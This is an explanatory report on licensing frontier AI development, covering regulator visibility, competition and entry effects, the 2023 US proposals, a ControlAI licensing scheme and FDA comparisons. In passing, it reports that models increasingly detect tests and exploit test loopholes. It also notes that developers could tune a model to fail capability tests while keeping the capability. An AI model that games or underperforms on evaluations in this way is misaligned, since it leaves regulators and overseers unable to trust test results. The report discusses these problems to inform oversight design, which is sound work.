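# Licensing AI development: what regulators would see and who would gain

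## What an AI licence is, what it shows a regulator, and what levelling means

An AI licence is a government permission that a developer must have to lawfully build or release an AI model. The government can refuse or withdraw it. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and legislators have proposed licences for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Supporters expect that regulators would learn of new capabilities early and that all developers would compete under the same rules. Critics respond that a licence protects the companies that already hold one.

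### Who knows first

The case for a licence begins with the fact that a developer's staff are the first people able to find out what a new model can do. A developer trains a model by passing huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) along the way. Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that these numbers are random at the start and the model can do nothing useful. By the end of training, it may be able to write software or solve mathematical problems.

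Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how long that head start can last. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review. For the next six weeks, only Anthropic and the outsiders it admitted, including government testers, could know that the model was able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic's own knowledge was also incomplete. Late in the evaluation, its staff discovered oversights that had put them at risk of underestimating the model, and the company was not confident that it had found them all.

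Some gaps in a developer's knowledge of its own model are hard to avoid. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that particular skills can appear abruptly as models grow, though other researchers dispute how often this happens, and that users keep finding abilities after release. Users found, for instance, that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers a good deal. Testing has since become harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Even a regulator with all the developer's files would share the developer's mistakes about what the model can do.

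In practice a regulator has far fewer files. It can learn about a model on public sale from user complaints, press coverage and the work of outside researchers, but none of these sources covers a model that only the developer's employees use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee such models but could only compel developers to provide it if that oversight already existed. Visibility is the usual word for what a regulator knows about models in development and their capabilities, and how early it knows it.

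How early a regulator sees a capability matters because capabilities spread. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes oversight of the frontier as a "preview" of what a much wider range of people, some of them malicious, will soon be able to do. The time before others catch up can be short. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source saying that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model.

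A law also has to specify which models it covers before anyone knows what they can do. The usual method is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a first marker, perhaps more than any model had used at that time. A threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure while still planning the training run, but computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, and smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Companies also design around thresholds. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia made slower ones just under the limit.

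Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once copies are on thousands of private computers, withdrawing permission does not retrieve them. Weights can also spread against the developer's wishes. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Refusing permission for such a model achieves very little unless the regulator does so before release.

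### From disclosure to permission

Governments can ask for much less than a licence. The duties below run from lightest to heaviest, and laws often combine several.

| Duty | What the authority learns | When it learns it | Can it say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The facts that the law lists, in the developer's own account | On set dates, at release or after an incident | No, though it may punish silence or false statements |
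| Registration | That a model exists, who built it, and a basic description | Before training, at a compute threshold or before release, depending on the law | No, provided the filing is complete |
| Pre-release review | The results of its own examination of a finished or nearly finished model | Usually days or weeks before release | Not unless another law gives it that power |
| Licence to release | The evidence in the application and the answers to its questions | Before release | Yes, and it can withdraw the licence later |
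| Licence to develop | Training plans, security measures and early test results | Before and during training | Yes, possibly before the model exists |

A disclosure duty is a duty to publish or report stated facts, such as safety plans, test results or incidents. What an authority learns depends on which facts the duty covers. For models in internal use, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The paper covers both public documents and confidential reports to governments. Competitors see the same facts as the regulator only if those facts are published.

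Registration requires a developer to tell a government agency that a model exists and to describe it, but the model doesn't have to meet any standard. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare registration to ticking a box, whereas a licence involves real deliberation by officials. They also warn that the names can be misleading. American law requires "registration" of pesticides, but the environmental agency weighs costs and benefits and must approve the product, so this registration is really a licence. A disclosure duty can have a similar effect to a licence if complying is expensive enough to limit who can afford to build a model.

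In a pre-release review, government experts examine a model before the public can use it. This can give them much better information than a form. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and observed it carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. An institute can produce such findings without any power to stop a release. But developers may wait for the review anyway, for example because they fear losing government contracts or provoking a stricter law. If they do, the review becomes a de facto licence, a permission that developers wait for although no law requires it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) applied the phrase to the Trump administration's unpublished framework for AI models.

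A true licence can cover the hardware, the training or the deployment of a model, which Smith treats separately. Smith suggests that Microsoft could hold a licence for its data centre, while its partner OpenAI could hold one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. Approval regulation is licensing for release in which the product must be tested before the regulator decides whether to veto its sale, as happens with new drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates seriously considering approval regulation for frontier AI, but lists a good deal of groundwork that governments would have to finish first.

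An agency that registers training runs before they start hears about a model months earlier than an agency that only licenses releases, so visibility does not improve steadily down the table. If developers may use unlicensed models internally, the second agency may learn nothing about the most capable model in existence, because nobody has applied to release it. Kwon and Casper add that internal models change continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates of a commercial product, so even a thorough review describes the model as it stood on one day.

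An official with a veto can withhold permission until a question is answered, which gives them more leverage than an official who can only write a letter. But the veto also gives developers a reason to hide things or avoid looking for them. Guha and colleagues note that if a high score on a capability test would bring a model under a rule, its developer could adjust the model to fail the test while keeping the capability. How much a regulator learns from a licence therefore depends on whether officials can run their own tests and are skilled enough to notice when a model is performing below its ability.

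### Three meanings of levelling

Levelling means making competition more equal. Supporters of licensing often say it would level the field, but they can mean different things by this.

One meaning of levelling is equal safety costs. If every developer has to pay for the same tests and security, none can undercut the others by leaving them out. Another is equal access to the market, which mostly concerns incumbents and entrants. An incumbent is a developer already at the frontier when a rule takes effect, and an entrant is one trying to reach the frontier or to sell in competition with incumbents. Access is level to the extent that an entrant can get permission on terms no harder to meet than the incumbent's.

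The remaining meaning of levelling is equal knowledge, both between regulator and firm and between rival firms. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) calls it "a dangerous dynamic" when legislators must rely on the few private companies that know about AI risks to explain them. Between firms, the question is whether rivals learn what the leading developer has found, including which dangers to test for.

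A single rule can advance one of these and set back another. If developers must report their test results to a regulator in confidence, the rule narrows the gap between what the regulator knows and what the firms know, but the firms learn nothing new about one another. If the law makes them publish the results instead, smaller developers learn which failures to look for, but the leader loses part of its advantage and has a reason to write as vaguely as the law allows. Publication can even weaken competition. Guha and colleagues cite a study of petrol stations in which compulsory price disclosure did so by making it easier for the operators to coordinate.

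Developers can also have unequal knowledge of the rule. Conner lists as an open question who has access to the American framework. A developer that has been through a review knows roughly what the reviewers look for, while an entrant without access to the framework has to guess.

### An illustration: the test that neither developer runs alone

The argument about equal safety costs is easiest to follow with numbers. None of these comes from a real company.

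Two developers, A and B, are about to release competing models. The market is worth $200 million, and if they release on equal terms, each earns $100 million. A safety test costs $30 million. A developer that skips the test while its rival runs it gets to market sooner and takes $15 million of sales from the rival. But every untested model released costs each developer an expected $20 million, because an accident with either model would frighten away the customers of both.

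| Choice | Earnings with no rule | Earnings with a licence that requires the test |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | $70 million each | $70 million each |
| One tests, the other skips | Tester $35 million, skipper $95 million | Tester $170 million, skipper nothing |
| Both skip | $60 million each | Nothing for either |

In the column with no rule, if B tests, A earns $95 million by skipping the test and $70 million by testing. If B skips, A earns $60 million by skipping and $35 million by testing. Either way A is $25 million better off without the test, and so is B. Both therefore skip and earn $60 million each, when each could have earned $70 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not solve it, since each developer gains by breaking the promise.

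Under the licence, a developer that skips the test has nothing it can legally sell. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and both developers earn $70 million. This is why a developer could sincerely want its own industry licensed.

But a licence is only one way to remove the example's $25 million incentive to skip the test. A fine of more than $25 million would also work if every offender had to pay, as would a fine of more than $50 million if the authorities caught half of them. A licence differs because the developer has to show its test first, so nobody needs to catch it afterwards. A disclosure duty could also work if customers would take more than $25 million of business away from a developer that admitted to skipping the test.

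The developers' interest in the rule also depends on how much they would lose from an accident. If the expected loss from each untested model falls from $20 million to $12 million, two developers that both skip testing earn $76 million each, and they prefer a market in which nobody tests. A licence might still be justified by the harm to everyone else, which the table doesn't include, but the industry would no longer gain from it.

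Suppose no authority can make B run the test, because B is abroad or publishes open weights that A's customers can download. The rule still requires A to test, so A, the careful developer, is held to its worst outcome of $35 million while B gets $95 million.

In the table, a licensed developer earns $170 million when the regulator keeps its only rival off the market, which is $100 million more than it earns in fair competition. An incumbent therefore has a strong incentive to press for a test that it can pass and others cannot. If it succeeds, the result is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour considering licences, see the risk as greatest where officials lack expertise and depend on the firms for it. A regulator that knows less than the firms it regulates can thus end up making it harder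 for new developers to enter the market.

### An illustration: $10 million and thirty days

In game tables, the two developers are equals, but smaller companies usually complain that this is not so. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) makes the same point about cost, saying that certification and continuous audit carry high fixed costs (costs that stay the same however much a company sells), which raise the barrier to entering the market.

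Suppose, again for illustration, that holding a licence costs every developer $10 million a year in staff, tests and audits. An incumbent with yearly revenue of $50 billion spends 0.02 per cent of it on the licence. An entrant with revenue of $50 million spends 20 per cent, a thousand times the share. Revenue may exaggerate the burden, because young AI companies often rely on investors' money. If the entrant has raised $2 billion, the licence costs 0.5 per cent of that each year. But spending 20 per cent of revenue on a licence could easily deter a company without such backing from entering.

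Now suppose a review delays each new model by 30 days, and rivals need about 180 days to match the leader's model. If the rivals' models also spend 30 days in review, the leader still has the market to itself for 180 days, starting a month later. If the rivals are exempt, or sell from a country with no such rule, the review uses up a sixth of the lead and leaves 150 days. A six-month lead is plausible. Anderljung and colleagues date Gopher, a model from the British laboratory DeepMind that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, to about seven months after GPT-3's announcement. The report about OpenAI and Mythos suggests that a lead can be much shorter now, and a 30-day wait that rivals did not share would take up half of a 60-day lead.

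So the delay does not automatically favour incumbents, because whoever is ahead loses the most from it, and at the frontier that is usually an incumbent. The financial effect is mixed. If all of the entrant's $50 million annual revenue comes from the delayed model, 30 days hold back about $4 million of sales, which together with the fixed cost is about 28 per cent of its revenue. The incumbent can keep selling its older models. If its new one would add $5 billion a year, the same 30 days hold back roughly $410 million, a hundred times the entrant's figure but less than 1 per cent of the incumbent's revenue. Either company may recover part of the money later, but the entrant is the one that could run out of cash first.

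Legislators often respond with a size exemption, which is levelling as far as access is concerned. If the law applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, the entrant's cost falls from $10 million to zero and it can sell its model the day it is ready. If it is chasing an incumbent that had to wait, it also gains 30 days on that incumbent.

The reverse is true of safety costs. The exempt entrant may skip the test that its licensed rival must pay for, so the $35 million and $95 million of the earlier example apply again. The regulator also can't see what the entrant builds. This matters because small companies can build powerful models. Guha and colleagues recall that OpenAI was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT. Growth also becomes a little more expensive, since a company that passes $500 million takes on a new cost equal to 2 per cent of its revenue.

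A threshold based on computation instead would cover every frontier model, whoever made it. It would exempt the many companies that build modest models, but it would not help a small company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to cross the threshold to get there. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. With $9 million of public money, the entrant would pay $1 million for its licence, or 2 per cent of revenue, but it would still have to run the test and report the results. It would also have to wait the 30 days, unless the government hired enough reviewers to shorten the wait.

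## The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI developers

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to consider licensing his own industry. He gave his most specific answer in the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), when Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass set tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself onto other computers, and independent experts would check the results.

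Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover. Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, but he preferred a list of capabilities and suggested two: changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for models that might come later, as developers approached artificial general intelligence (a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work), rather than for the models of 2023.

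Altman asked the senators several times to spare start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. When Senator Cory Booker worried that a few companies would control AI, Altman agreed that only a few could afford to train frontier models, but pointed to the many new businesses building products on OpenAI's technology, which are OpenAI's customers. He also praised start-ups that train their own models, but one that caught up with OpenAI would by then have crossed the licensing threshold.

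He saw some advantage in having few companies at the leading edge, because the government would have fewer to watch. A concentrated industry can therefore be easier to monitor. An agency with four licensees can get to know each of them well, so it has its own reason not to want many more.

Others at the hearing were warier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, supported a new agency but feared a show of regulation that would only "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley expected the companies to gain control of any agency that regulated them, and preferred to let injured people sue the companies. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that their companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency that lacked scientific expertise.

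IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself. But when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether developers should need a licence for these tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes", and she later agreed with Booker that the country might come to need a specialised agency. Google similarly told the Commerce Department that June that it preferred each sector's existing regulators to a single department for AI. Under either plan, officials would learn about a model when somebody put it to a regulated use, possibly long after its developer knew what it could do.

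Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, repeated Altman's idea soon after the hearing, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). When Blumenthal and Hawley produced their own licensing plan, Smith called it "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*.

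The two senators announced their plan on 8 September 2023. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Under the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting to hold a licence, and the body could audit applicants.

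This plan was broader than Altman's. It named GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, as an example of a model that would need a licence, and it had no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies. It also did more to give everyone the same information about models. The full text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require developers to tell users about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. It would also require the oversight body to keep a public database of models and serious incidents, which small developers could read as easily as consumers could. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff were meant to guard against regulatory capture.

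Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. Congress passed no licensing law. The two senators later introduced a bill on government oversight of the most advanced AI systems. PYMNTS contrasted the bill with a White House policy of mostly unfettered development.

### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

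The Blumenthal-Hawley plan listed the programmes a developer would need but did not specify the stage at which it would need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues had discussed this in a July 2023 paper. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and according to the paper, not all of them endorsed every claim.

The paper separates a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards, and it would keep the licence only while it continued to meet them. The paper sketches how test results might determine the terms of release. A model that showed no sign of severe risk would face no special restrictions. If the tests left serious doubt, the developer might have to limit who could obtain the weights and monitor the model closely for perhaps a year. If a model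 was dangerous only in some uses, the developer could block those uses and offer the model to customers whose identity it had checked. If nobody could control the severe risks, the developer would keep the model off the market and consider deleting it.

A development licence would come earlier, before a large training run. To get one, the developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and had assessed the risks of the run. Anderljung and colleagues found precedents outside AI. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

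The authors thought deployment licences alone might be inadequate because a model can do harm before anyone applies to release it. Someone may steal it, or its developer may let employees and paid testers use it for months, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some developers may never release their best model and instead use it to invent things to sell.

Altman was making a different point, but an example in his testimony shows how much earlier regulators could learn of a model by licensing development. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it. An agency that licensed only deployment could have first heard of GPT-4 at the end of that testing, whereas one that licensed development would have known about the training run before it began. Since training a frontier model can itself take several months, the difference might have been most of a year.

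Anderljung and colleagues call this visibility an added benefit of overseeing development, and expect it to help regulators update their rules faster. This is plausible, but it was a prediction, because no government had yet licensed a frontier training run. The benefit is also a weak argument for licences in particular. A licence gives regulators the leverage of a veto, but they can get information without one. The same paper lists mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to inform regulators, and a simple duty to register training runs would have revealed GPT-4 just as early.

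"Frontier AI Regulation" did not recommend licensing straight away. It argued that licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of the time would burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Good tests for dangerous capabilities hardly existed, and rules written too early might lock in the wrong ones. The paper also recommended that governments hire experts first, and that they guard against regulatory capture by rotating officials between roles and making them wait before taking jobs with the companies they had regulated. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted licensing sooner, and their proposal would have covered GPT-4 itself.

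### One developer and three licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, later drew up a scheme detailed enough to test on an imaginary company. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, a small government testing body, into an independent agency run by commissioners from both parties. The agency would mainly issue three kinds of licence.

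| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second | Track the hardware and check who the customers are |
| Training | Developers planning a training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Present detailed plans for limiting risk in development and use, including how to shut the system down |
| Application | Developers building a product on a licensed model | Declare the purposes and sectors it is for |

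The compute threshold measures operations per second, while the training threshold measures total operations. A data centre running at exactly 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. The compute licence would therefore cover many data centres far too small to train a frontier model, and the agency would have a record of the country's computing power that extends well beyond frontier developers.

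Suppose a developer called Larch plans a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, fifty times the training threshold, and wants to finish it in 100 days. It rents a data centre that can sustain nearly 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, about 580 times the compute threshold. The data centre's owner holds the compute licence. From the owner's records, a regulator would learn that Larch is a customer and where the chips are, but not necessarily what Larch does with the chips, because ControlAI asks for checks on customers and hardware and does not mention reports on each job.

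The agency would learn much more from Larch's own application for a training licence, which it would receive before training starts. Officials would learn that Larch is planning a large run, what it intends the model for, and how it would limit the risks and shut the model down. They would not learn what the model will be able to do, since Larch does not know either.

The agency might also miss how Larch trains its model. Suppose Larch has found a method that gets ten times as much out of every operation. It tested the method on a small model using 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, half the threshold, so it didn't apply for a license. If the method works, the small model can do what used to take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, five times the threshold, and Larch's most important advance that year is in a model the agency has never heard of. On the application form, Larch's big run looks like any other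 company's run of that size. The agency could demand a description of every new method, but it would then hold Larch's most valuable secret. Anderljung and colleagues, who worry about leaks, advise regulators to collect only what they clearly need.

Once the big model is finished, Larch's engineers start using it to write code. It isn't clear whether they need an application licence for this. That licence is for developers who build applications on a licensed model, and ControlAI does not specify whether an in-house tool counts as an application. If it doesn't, the agency may have heard nothing since it approved the training plan. It would then be no better informed than outsiders were during the six weeks when Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the announcement. ControlAI wants the agency to monitor development as it happens, and the agency could require regular test results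 as a condition of the training licence, but test results are not on the list of what applicants must supply.

One of the scheme's prohibitions could make internal use harder for regulators to see. ControlAI would ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, whatever their size. If Larch's engineers let the model write the training code for its successor, they might be breaking the law, which would give them a strong motive not to disclose the use that officials most need to know about.

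The last application comes from one of Larch's customers, a small company that sells software to hospitals. The company declares its purpose and sector. Approval is automatic if the product is substantially similar to an already licensed one, with no significant gain in capability. This burden is fairly light, and the applications would show the agency where people use each model, but not what users later discover it can do, unless the licence also required the company to report that.

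### Would a licence protect the companies that hold one?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed letting only certain licensed companies build the most advanced models. They argued that a few big companies already stood to take most of the profit from AI, and that licensing would shut out everyone else. They also warned that when thousands of products run on one model, a single security flaw exposes them all. They regarded the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture already under way, and expected those who benefited to dismiss critics as outsiders who lacked expertise.

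Altman's proposal and the design in Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 paper put no limit on the number of licences, so how much they would exclude developers depends on the cost of a licence relative to a frontier developer's other costs. The paper estimates that a training run at its suggested threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. A licence costing $10 million a year, as in the earlier illustration, would add about a tenth to that. Few companies able to raise $100 million would be deterred by the extra $10 million. This is the argument for a high threshold, which Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King adopted in their framework. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office, describes safeguards for "only the very largest and most advanced models".

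ControlAI's threshold is a tenth as high, so a training run at that level would have cost around $10 million at 2023 prices. The $10 million licence would double the bill, which could stop a well-run start-up. The problem grows as computing gets cheaper, because a fixed threshold then applies to developers with smaller budgets. Anderljung and colleagues even suggest lowering the threshold over time to keep up with more efficient training. That would keep capable models in the regulator's view, but it would also bring in developers with less money to comply. Anderljung and colleagues concede that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and want governments to be able to act against abuses of dominance.

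Tom Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In his article for Brookings, he writes that the government meant broadcasting licences to prevent interference and to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. But the industry successfully pressed for weaker obligations, and the licences came to protect "the business interests of those fortunate enough" to hold one. He says licence holders grew rich because they were protected from competition, then used the resulting political power to preserve that protection.

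The comparison is imperfect because spectrum is scarce and, as Wheeler himself notes, AI algorithms are not. Two stations cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same town, so licensing one means refusing another, but an AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests. Wheeler's account of how the obligations weakened still applies, because it depends on a few rich licensees having more at stake, and more patience, than their opponents. ControlAI's proposal to fund the agency through fees from the companies it regulates would add to the risk. If only a handful of developers trained models above the threshold, the agency might hesitate to refuse one of them.

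Defenders of licensing can point to the gain from ending a race to cut safety costs, which left both developers better off in the earlier two-developer game. There was some evidence of such a race at the 2023 hearing. Marcus told the senators that competition between search engines had forced Alphabet, Google's parent, to rush out products and give less attention to safety, and Blumenthal said he hoped to avoid a "race to the bottom". But this was testimony, and nobody had measured how much testing the companies were skipping. OpenAI had also held GPT-4 back for half a year without being legally required to, so a company could evidently resist the pressure.

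A high threshold fits this argument rather well, because the developers with the most reason to race are near the front and therefore above the threshold. Exempting a company several years behind them reduces safety only a little. The exemption does much more harm when a company below the threshold gets close enough to take customers from a licensed rival.

### Models outside the licence

The other main criticism is that the most worrying models would escape licensing. Wheeler again draws on the FCC, whose officers once traced a pirate radio station to an attic in Brooklyn and found an ordinary laptop connected to a transmitter that anyone could buy. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy, because developers such as Meta give away capable models that users can modify at home. Enforcement would probably be harder than with radio. Pirate stations have to broadcast, so the FCC can find them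 by driving around with direction-finding equipment, but a model running on a laptop gives off no such signal.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was Falcon, one of the most capable open-weight models of mid-2023. An institute in Abu Dhabi trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, which Narayanan and Kapoor estimated cost less than $1 million. At the rental prices they quote, the cost would have been about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate is at the low end, though bulk customers pay less.

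Under ControlAI's thresholds, the owner of the data centre used to train Falcon would have needed a licence, but the model's developer would not. Nvidia rates these chips at about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second each, so 384 of them reach roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, just enough for an American data centre to need a compute licence. In 60 days they could perform at most 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a sixteenth of the training threshold.

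Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such models will keep improving at any given cost. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every fifteen months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in eight and a half years. Policing everyone who could afford to build one would then take extraordinary surveillance, so licensing would delay the spread of such models by a few years at most. Defenders of licensing might reply that this delay would be valuable if companies and governments used it to repair the weaknesses that a dangerous model could exploit.

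Foreign developers are even harder to regulate. Senator Richard Durbin pointed out at the hearing that even an excellent American agency would have no authority over what might "bombard us from outside the United States". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Altman replied that America could set standards that others would have to follow, because of its power over the supply of advanced chips. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use. Few users would move abroad to get access to a model, and most developers want their business. Both approaches work on companies that need American chips or customers, but not on model weights posted on a foreign website, which users can download without buying anything.

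When AI development escapes licensing, regulators lose more control than visibility. Open-weight models are the easiest kind to examine, since a regulator's staff can download them and test them for as long as they like. But the regulator loses the early warning that licensing would provide. If a foreign developer rents chips in America, the cloud provider's customer checks might restore some of that warning.

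Wheeler makes both criticisms, but they are in some tension. If free, unlicensed models are good enough for most customers, a licence is worth much less to the companies that hold one. Both criticisms can be right only if the market splits, so that licensed companies are protected from competition at the frontier while customers use free models for everything below it. Customers who need the most capable model would then pay more because of the lack of competition.

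### The 2023 premises in 2026

Altman and Anderljung and colleagues agreed that the models of 2023 were not dangerous enough to license. That premise no longer holds. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues lists "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" among its examples of what would make a model dangerous enough to regulate as a frontier model, and Mythos Preview fits that description.

The 2023 worry about immature tests has held up better. Researchers know far more about testing than they did then, but Bengio and colleagues found that the models have become harder to test. A licensing agency set up now would have much better reasons to refuse a model than in 2023, but might still have trouble proving them.

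Both sides' predictions about cost have held up so far. Altman said that very few companies would be able to train frontier models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company reportedly close behind was OpenAI, not a start-up. Narayanan and Kapoor said that any given level of capability would keep getting cheaper. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of V3, a model that scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

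V3 is a problem for anyone who wants to license AI development by computation. The figures DeepSeek published on the model's size and training data imply that the run took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Outside estimates for the original GPT-4, a weaker model, are about six times higher. Even if DeepSeek had trained V3 in California, it would not have needed a training licence from ControlAI's proposed agency, and the run used only about 3% of the computation needed to reach a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold. Wheeler's description of open models as smaller and less powerful, but good enough for many purposes, was fair in early 2024 but understated their abilities by the end of that year.

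Computation is still a reasonable guide to which developers will reach a new capability first, because the leaders use the most, but it predicts poorly who will have the same capability a year or two later. A licence with the thresholds proposed in 2023 would let a regulator see the leaders early but would miss many of the developers that follow them.

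## Drug, device and data protection rules: measured effects on new entrants

No government has adopted any of the 2023 licensing schemes, so both sides have had to argue by comparison with other industries. They most often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and the riskier medical devices. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes Gary Marcus asking Congress for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", and by May 2026 the White House was interested in the analogy too. Economists and political scientists have measured the FDA's effects on companies for decades, and their results don't all favour one side.

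### How a veto produces information

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without showing the government that it was safe. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for approving AI models before release, describes the disaster that changed the law. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Massengill's laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether the liquid was poisonous, so the company had no bad result to conceal. An American Medical Association laboratory ran the first toxicity test, after doctors had reported deaths.

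A disclosure duty would have been useless here, because a company can report only what it knows. Approval regulation forces the company to learn more by requiring tests. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and his co-author Carson Ezell stress that the required tests and the regulator's veto reinforce each other.

A drug company must register a molecule with the FDA before studying it in people. In Phase I, it gives the drug to people without the disease to check for basic toxicity. In Phases II and III, it gives the drug to patients to see whether it works and what harm it does. The FDA sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. Finally, the company submits a huge file of evidence, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug.

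The FDA's power to veto a drug affects the company's behaviour long before the FDA decides. The FDA usually wants more evidence than the company would need to satisfy itself, so the company runs more trials. It also runs them the way officials prefer, because a badly designed trial won't win approval. Since the newest drugs earn the most, even a rich company will soon need the FDA's permission again and has good reason not to mislead it. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost comes from the trials and very little from the official decision.

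Once a drug is on sale, the FDA loses much of this leverage. Companies often commit to running further studies after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 after five years. Some of the unfinished studies may have needed more time, but a company whose drug is already earning money has little reason to hurry. An AI regulator that let a developer release a model in return for a promise of later testing should expect similar delays.

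Other people also learn from the trials, because a drug's label must include trial information. This can help an unknown company by giving doctors a reason to trust its product. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared medical devices in the United States and the European Union. They estimated that without information from testing, the risk would severely reduce the use of new devices. In their model, American policy maximised the total benefit to buyers and sellers, while the EU could have increased that benefit by 20 per cent by requiring more testing before sale. This is a serious argument for using approval to level access to the market, though it assumes the tests are informative.

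### Advantage without capture

Larger drug companies have tended to get faster approvals, which critics of regulation usually blame on capture. The economist George Stigler advised scholars to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, argued that this inference often fails. In his model, large, old companies do better than small, new ones even when no company can influence the regulator.

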